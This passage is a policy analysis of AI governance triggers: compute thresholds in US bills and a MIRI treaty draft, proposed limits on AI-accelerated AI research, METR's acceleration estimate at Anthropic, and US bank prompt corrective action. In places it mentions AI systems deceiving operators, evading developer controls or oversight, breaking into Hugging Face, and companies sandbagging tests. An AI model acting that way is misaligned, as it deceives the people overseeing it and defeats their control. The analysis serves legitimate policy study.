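Other provisions make tightening easier. A new rule normally waits 60 days so that Congress can review it, but the administrator could skip the wait to contain a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule, but the agency could then reissue it with one important threshold changed by 20%, and the bill would treat it as a different rule. If Congress rejected a threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, the agency could try again with 6 × 10^23. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not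 pose major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite bias, since its Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. CAIP's approach makes sense because the initial thresholds are guesses and AI systems get cheaper to build every year. But the 20% provision would let an agency wear Congress down, and even Zvi, who supports most of CAIP's bill, wants it removed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read.

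The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a revised bill a year later. It would require private auditors to confirm that a developer's safeguards are adequate before the government issues a deployment permit, and it would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. At the rental price assumed for the FRONTIER Act, the run in the example would cost about $120 million. If that were all the company spent on training, the 2025 bill would exempt it, although the 2024 version could have stopped the run halfway.

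### Compulsory evaluation without a pass mark

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

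The bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) bars a developer from releasing a model if the developer refuses to cooperate, but not if the model does badly in the tests. The article reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" before release, but the bill contains no such criteria.

The example run crosses this threshold during reinforcement learning, as it does in California. If the company planned to cross it, its duties probably start when it takes steps to begin the run. Suppose the department then finds that the finished model deceives its operators and can help a terrorist group build a weapon. The company gets a formal report identifying the risks, and the department develops recommended containment measures, but the company can still release the model the next day.

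The findings would instead go into a plan for permanent federal oversight. The Energy Secretary would have to send the plan to Congress within 360 days of the Act's passage and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these measures, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

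In practice, the department might have more power than this suggests. The bill sets no limit on how long an evaluation can take or how much information the department can request, so officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the scheme de facto regulation that would certainly develop into active regulation. A company could challenge a request that wasn't "necessary to carry out the program", but it would lose time doing so.

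The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill may still allow the department to seek earlier disclosure, because a company becomes a covered developer when it starts a training run, and the department could presumably ask for information then. But the ban on release applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally while it disputed the request.

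The Secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That would protect developers from sudden changes, but dangerous models below the existing threshold would stay outside the programme until Congress acted.

### A treaty with a banned band

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty that would begin with the United States and China. They work at MIRI and define superintelligence, for the treaty's purposes, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their limits are:

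- below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs approval in advance and is subject to monitoring
- above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited
- for models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP is prohibited

The example run is more than 100 times over the limit, so it could never start. A company could apply to train a much smaller model, with 20 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

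6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The company would first have to disclose all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. If the company wanted to double the data, the training compute would total 1.2 × 10^24 operations and the treaty would forbid the run, however well the model had done in tests. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

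The rule for older models would affect far more companies. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, too little to meet the EU's one-third test. The treaty would require permission from both governments for that fine-tuning, and would ban fine-tuning the model on about 41 billion tokens or more.

### Why the limit is so far below the frontier

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the US state laws. In 2025, a training run of that size cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and several well-known models had already exceeded the threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

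MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but testing a finished model might be too late. Companies can use scaling laws to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but it is difficult to forecast the model's real abilities from that, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

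The limit also allows for progress before the treaty takes effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a 10^24 run would match today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years, because 3^4.2 ≈ 100. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, because the ban would otherwise lose its effect within a few years.

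An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a ban above the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. MIRI estimates that a developer could get about nine times as much from 10^24 FLOP two years later, which made the same limit considerably more permissive. The 2023 draft was also stricter in that it banned the possession and use of models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing ones, partly because nobody could recall weights that are already public.

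The fog analogy depends on how likely the cliff is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and if the chance is that high, they are surely right that a cautious limit is worth much lost progress. Someone who puts the risk far lower could accept every point about uncertainty and still reject the ban, because the treaty would prevent the development of useful models, require intrusive inspections and expand governments' power to monitor researchers. The low limit doesn't guarantee safety either. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the treaty begins.

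### Who could move the treaty's limits

The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Suppose a new method makes it possible to train a dangerous model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the technical body cuts the limit to 10^23. If either country objects, the limit returns to 10^24 a month later. The veto would stop one country from using the technical body against the other, but it favours the existing limit, which protects less as training methods improve. The treaty would serve its purpose better if both countries had to agree before an emergency reduction could be reversed, though governments might be less willing to sign it.

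Enforcement would also depend on finding the chips. The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. At full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

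### Using tests to adjust the line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives capability tests a smaller role than CAIP does. A compute threshold alone would trigger a pause in training. Tests would help experts decide when to lower the threshold, because a model that matches earlier ones with less compute shows that training has become more efficient.

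Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The example run would reach it after about 8.3 trillion of its planned 60 trillion tokens. Then another company's model matches earlier models trained with 10^25 FLOP on a broad set of tests, using only a quarter of the training compute. If regulators reduced the threshold in proportion, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the example run would have to stop after about 2.1 trillion tokens. The paper doesn't prescribe a formula, and it calls for a large safety margin because tests are imprecise.

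The advantage is that nobody has to identify the exact capability that makes a model dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests can't find dangers nobody has thought of, but a broad set of tests can still track general progress. An error would leave the threshold somewhat too high or too low, whereas under CAIP's bill, a test that missed a dangerous capability could let the model that has it continue training.

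Both designs give developers a reason to do badly in tests. CAIP's bill makes it a crime to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score. In the compute scheme, a company that finds a more efficient method might keep it secret, because reporting it would lower the threshold for everyone, including itself.

### Would fixing the steps in advance avoid delay?

Supporters of built-in escalation have a fair amount of evidence that legislators react slowly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models appeared only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Two months later, Congress still had no consensus on what to do, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

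Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting for clearer evidence would make control harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one, and more chips will be in circulation, possibly in secret facilities.

The executive branch can act quickly without any agreed steps, as it did with its export letter to Anthropic in June 2026. But Anthropic had no notice of what would trigger the restriction or what would end it. Writing escalation into law would help with both if the law specified the conditions.

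The proposals are weakest on when to impose a ban, because nobody can yet say which measurement should halt development. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, found general agreement that regulators need several types of threshold for different purposes, but noted that the right values remain unclear. CAIP left its top level for the agency to define. The Senate bill would collect data first and let Congress decide later. Only the treaty sets a firm threshold for a ban, which it bases on compute instead of danger.

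The Senate bill's definitions show how hard it is to write a workable condition for a ban. The bill counts a system as having escaped control if it behaves contrary to its instructions, which nearly every chatbot does occasionally. That definition is reasonable for collecting data but would be unworkable as a condition for a ban. To count as superintelligence, a system must match or exceed people in most domains and "potentially exhibit" an ability to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape oversight. Two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model met that definition. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026; Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*, 2026). Any such ban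 needs a way to tell when a model is approaching superintelligence.

Developers disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary stop. A score of 80% on a benchmark is poor grounds for banning a model permanently, but it may be enough to justify 60 days of review. Legislators could therefore set a crude trigger for a short halt now and require stronger evidence to extend it. Bank regulators also escalate in steps, though a bank's capital is easier to measure than a model's danger.

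A temporary halt also needs a condition for ending it, or it could become permanent by default. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until there are strong controls on misuse and a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but they do not specify the details. Those conditions are at least as hard to measure as the ones for starting a halt.

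## Proposed limits on AI that speeds up AI research

Bans on large training runs restrict which models a company may build. Since September 2026, politicians and AI executives have also proposed restricting how a company uses its existing models to develop better ones. None of these limits is law. The most prominent comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors.

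### Why self-improvement would need its own trigger

A model that speeds up AI research can fail to set off the other triggers. Its developer may use it internally long before releasing it, and the EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only for research. The model may also pose little direct danger to the public, but its successors could be dangerous if they arrive faster than anyone can test them or write rules for them. The European Commission took almost a year to recruit its scientific panel. If AI research ran at twice its old pace, that time would bring almost two years' worth of progress.

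The other concern is human control. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still unsure about alignment, which means getting models to reliably do what people intend. A model could pass a hidden flaw on to a successor it helped train, and people who no longer understood the process might not notice.

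AI already does some AI research. The blog Noahpinion cites an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Two people are a very small comparison group, and many research questions have no score to improve.

### Amodei's five principles

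Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he outlined a federal law with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
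- compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security have not improved to match

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The fifth element would turn the companies' own if-then policies into law. As with those policies, the difficulty is deciding which safeguards match which capability.

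Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei argues that AI self-improvement is a matter of degree. At one extreme, companies have for years used models to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement. He thinks the law needs a line between these extremes and proposes the waiting period as a way to draw it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

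Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Any model that advances the frontier |
| What starts the clock | Presumably the end of training | The end of training |
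| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Forbidden in the meantime | Using the model to make future frontier models more capable | The same, though safety and security work can use the model |
| Who can change the length | A qualified agency could increase it substantially | Anthropic |
| Who checks | Presumably the agency, with help from evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, which already hosts some outside evaluators |

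The wait forbids one use of the model. In the meantime, Amodei's other principles would require the company to assess the model's risks before using it internally, and government or licensed testers would examine it. If the tests went badly, the agency could lengthen the wait or the government could block the model. Otherwise the wait would end and the company could use the model for the forbidden purpose, whether or not anyone had learned much about it.

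Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 120 days. Under a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model 88% of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce this to half the time, and a 90-day wait to a quarter. During each wait, they would use the previous model. If the company finished a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one generation behind at all times.

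The rule may have two gaps. A company often has usable versions of a model before training ends, and a waiting period that starts when training ends might not cover them. A company could also improve a model in many small steps, none of which adds "significantly greater" capabilities. A law could address the second gap by adding up all the improvements since the last model that completed a waiting period, but this would still require measuring them.

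Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled the delay. Its model assumes that every small improvement triggers a new wait, which makes the estimated delay longer. In the group's median estimate, a 60-to-90-day rule starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The model's uncertainty is very wide, but its results suggest that the legal wait would delay these milestones by months rather than years.

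Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the estimate is roughly right, limiting how a company uses its best model matters much more than delaying one training run.

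Nothing obliges Anthropic to keep its 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. Writing it into the company's SB 53 framework would make it enforceable, at least until Anthropic changed the framework.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

Anthropic had already been showing a draft bill to congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

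Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its models. They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. The company could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving it available. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of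 Commerce could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

The draft would also override the state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim still considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft bill had no waiting period. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. He promised to revise the part on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model is open to abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*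 (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's statement and replies that some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government must be able to act before the case is argued in court.

Anthropic has a real grievance, since the export letter in June shut down its models without a published trigger or a hearing. But a fast court review after an emergency order would also protect a company from abuse, and would leave the public less exposed while the judge decides. Amodei's November essay is closer to that position. It calls for a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, and for federal law that mainly sets minimum standards for the states.

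### Khanna's ban

In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes the bill from a summary shared with CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, without human involvement, change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

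That agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

The two proposals differ most when officials do nothing, because Amodei's wait then lets the company go ahead after at most 90 days, while Khanna's ban stays in place. The ban is therefore safer if the agency is slow or short of staff, but it could also block harmless research that the wait would only delay.

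What Khanna's bill would prohibit depends on the meaning of "recursively self-improve". If the term covers any model that helps develop a better one, the bill would prohibit work that every leading company already does, but if it covers only a model that builds its successor without people, the bill may prohibit nothing until very late. Amodei's spectrum is a good argument against a simple yes-or-no definition, though his own phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also needs a measurable definition.

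### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning and other later training. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on up to N tokens, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) ÷ N

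A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki uses the term "perplexity", which is the same measure on another scale (e^loss, if the loss uses natural logarithms). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

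Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

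One advantage of using a model's loss as the trigger is that it tracks progress regardless of how much of the research AI has done, so nobody has to decide what counts as self-improvement. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. Developers can forecast loss, so they could often tell before a training run whether the model would cross the limit.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it for a limit. One is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.70 at Anthropic. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

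Davidmanheim explains part of the reason, which is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same 1,000 characters of code, with a total loss of 200. One divides the code into 250 tokens and the other into 320:

200 ÷ 250 = 0.80

200 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.63

Under a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models 0.2. That would make the units comparable, but the companies would also need a common test that none of them had trained on, and an outsider would have to keep it secret.

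Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A limit on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 alike, despite their different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss.

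The remaining objection is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then make a larger jump once the limit rose. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, since research continues with older models, but it at least keeps the strongest model out of that research.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that the companies' figures are hard to compare and that loss misses progress after pretraining. He also noted that loss doesn't show which dangers to test for and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so scores terribly on ordinary text. The three still think a limit on loss would do some good as part of a wider scheme.

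That verdict seems right. A regulator could use a standardised loss test as an early warning that a model needs closer examination, and pair it with tests of the finished model to catch gains from reinforcement learning. The loss test alone would be a poor basis for stopping development. OpenAI's proposal also names no outside verifier, while Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies, so for now each company would be testing its own models.

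### METR's measurement of acceleration

A law could instead rely on measurements of how fast AI research is moving. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

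They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's estimates show how much depends on the analysis:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
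| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

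Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers, which is plausible because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help rivals do the same. That risk is also a good reason for a regulator to see the evidence confidentially, since any duty based on it would otherwise depend on the company's own account.

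The assessment also showed that the public and private versions of a company report differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

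On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the acceleration is observed or expected. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A trigger based on expected progress takes effect early enough to be useful, as the EU's notification duty does when a provider learns in advance that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. But a provider can estimate FLOP from its plan for a training run, whereas a forecast of research speed depends on judgement and on data that only the company has. Anthropic chose to say that it had crossed the threshold, but a company facing a legal ban at that threshold would have an incentive to forecast a figure just below it.

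METR's figures illustrate such a dispute. If a statute set the trigger at twice the historical pace, the main estimate would fall just short of it, and the confidence interval would extend well to both sides of the trigger. The estimate is precise enough to support a duty to report or to admit evaluators, but far too uncertain to support a prohibition.

### Counting the compute spent on research

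*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring what a company does with its chips instead of how fast it progresses. The company would log every computing job, the chip time it used and, where relevant, the model and data involved. It would then sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else. It might publish the totals every two weeks and have a third-party auditor verify them.

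A law could then cap the share of computing that goes to capability research. In the paper's illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the company's computing serves customers. The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, because they would show whether a new model had written code or run experiments for the research teams before the period ended.

Sorting the jobs is the hard part because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are borderline in this way. They would count mixed work as capability research, which makes cheating harder but would also restrict some safety research. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to evade the rules. Nobody has tested that estimate under a real legal limit, but misreported chip time would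 be easier to detect than a biased forecast.

### Is a national limit enough?

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks Amodei's overall plan is too weak. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

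Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. But his September plan included coordination with China, along with export controls. Parekh writes that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A law that delayed automated research by two months would use up part of that lead, while a delay of several years would require China's cooperation.

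The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to make very capable models safe. If a few extra months of testing are enough, a national law could provide most of the benefit. If the work takes many years, the same law would be useful practice for a longer slowdown but could not replace it. Neither view is a reason to reject the waiting period, unless its supporters use it to delay negotiations.

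### A leading company writing rules for its rivals

Conservative critics object to the source of the proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, presents Amodei's essay as a request for the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and says his ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

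The October draft fits that warning well, since it would have made Anthropic's models hard to block and let evaluators certify themselves. The waiting period fits it less well, because Anthropic would have to change its behaviour too: its own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. A rule for models significantly more capable than existing ones would also restrain the leader most, and a rival that was catching up might not have to wait at all.

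Anthropic could still gain from the details of the law. If the law took effect just after Anthropic had used a strong new model for months of research, it would keep that advantage while others waited. Restraint may not hurt it much with investors either. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. Congress can reduce the risk that the details favor Anthropic by drafting the definitions and start date itself, with evidence from companies that would lose from Anthropic's version.

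Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety non-profits, not on what AI executives asked for. That avoids one conflict of interest, but the non-profits have interests too. One of them, METR, already does the kind of work that the bill would require auditors to do inside every frontier company.

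## Triggers in bank regulation and global health law

Most AI triggers in force are less than two years old, so there is little evidence of how they work under pressure. There is more evidence from three older triggers, which are used to make regulators act on failing banks, to declare international health emergencies, and to identify financial companies whose collapse could damage the whole economy.

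### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s, American bank regulators often foresaw trouble at banks but did too little about it. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases. Later that year, Congress replaced some of the regulators' discretion with a schedule called prompt corrective action. The schedule is based on capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything.

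The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines five categories of bank and what regulators must do in each, but leaves most of the figures to the regulators. eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions* gives the current ratios for banks under the Federal Reserve:

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
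| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios compare increasingly strict definitions of capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio does not use risk weights. A bank must meet the thresholds for all four ratios to be in either of the top two categories, so missing any one puts it in a lower category.

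No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Further restrictions apply as capital falls:

- An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank mostly can't grow, open branches or buy other companies.
- If a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take at least one further step, such as making it sell shares, capping the interest it pays or dismissing directors. Senior executives can't receive bonuses or raises without written approval.
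- If a bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator to take it over within 90 days.

The regulator can take other action instead of meeting the 90-day deadline if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter beginning 270 days after it entered the category. The exception is a bank that is solvent and improving and that the heads of both agencies certify as viable.

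A made-up bank shows how close together the categories are. It has $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital, and for simplicity only the leverage ratio and the 2% test matter:

| Total losses | Capital ÷ assets | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 ÷ 10,000 = 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| $250 million | 350 ÷ 9,750 ≈ 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| $350 million | 250 ÷ 9,650 ≈ 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
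| $420 million | 180 ÷ 9,580 ≈ 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

If the bank loses 4.2% of its assets, it falls from the top category to the bottom. In a severe crisis, that can happen before the first capital plan is due.

### What happened after 2008

The financial crisis was the first hard test of the schedule. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. At the end of the period, only about 30 of the 569 were open and no longer in trouble.

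*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that regulators generally took the required steps and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. The schedule also helped to stop failing banks from taking big risks in the hope of recovering, a common problem in the 1980s. But losses were still large, because capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's loans and management usually deteriorate well before its capital does, and some banks delay recognising losses on their loans.

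GAO found that measures of loan quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice) helped predict failures. More than 80% of failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. So regulators often had earlier warnings, but the schedule did not force them to act.

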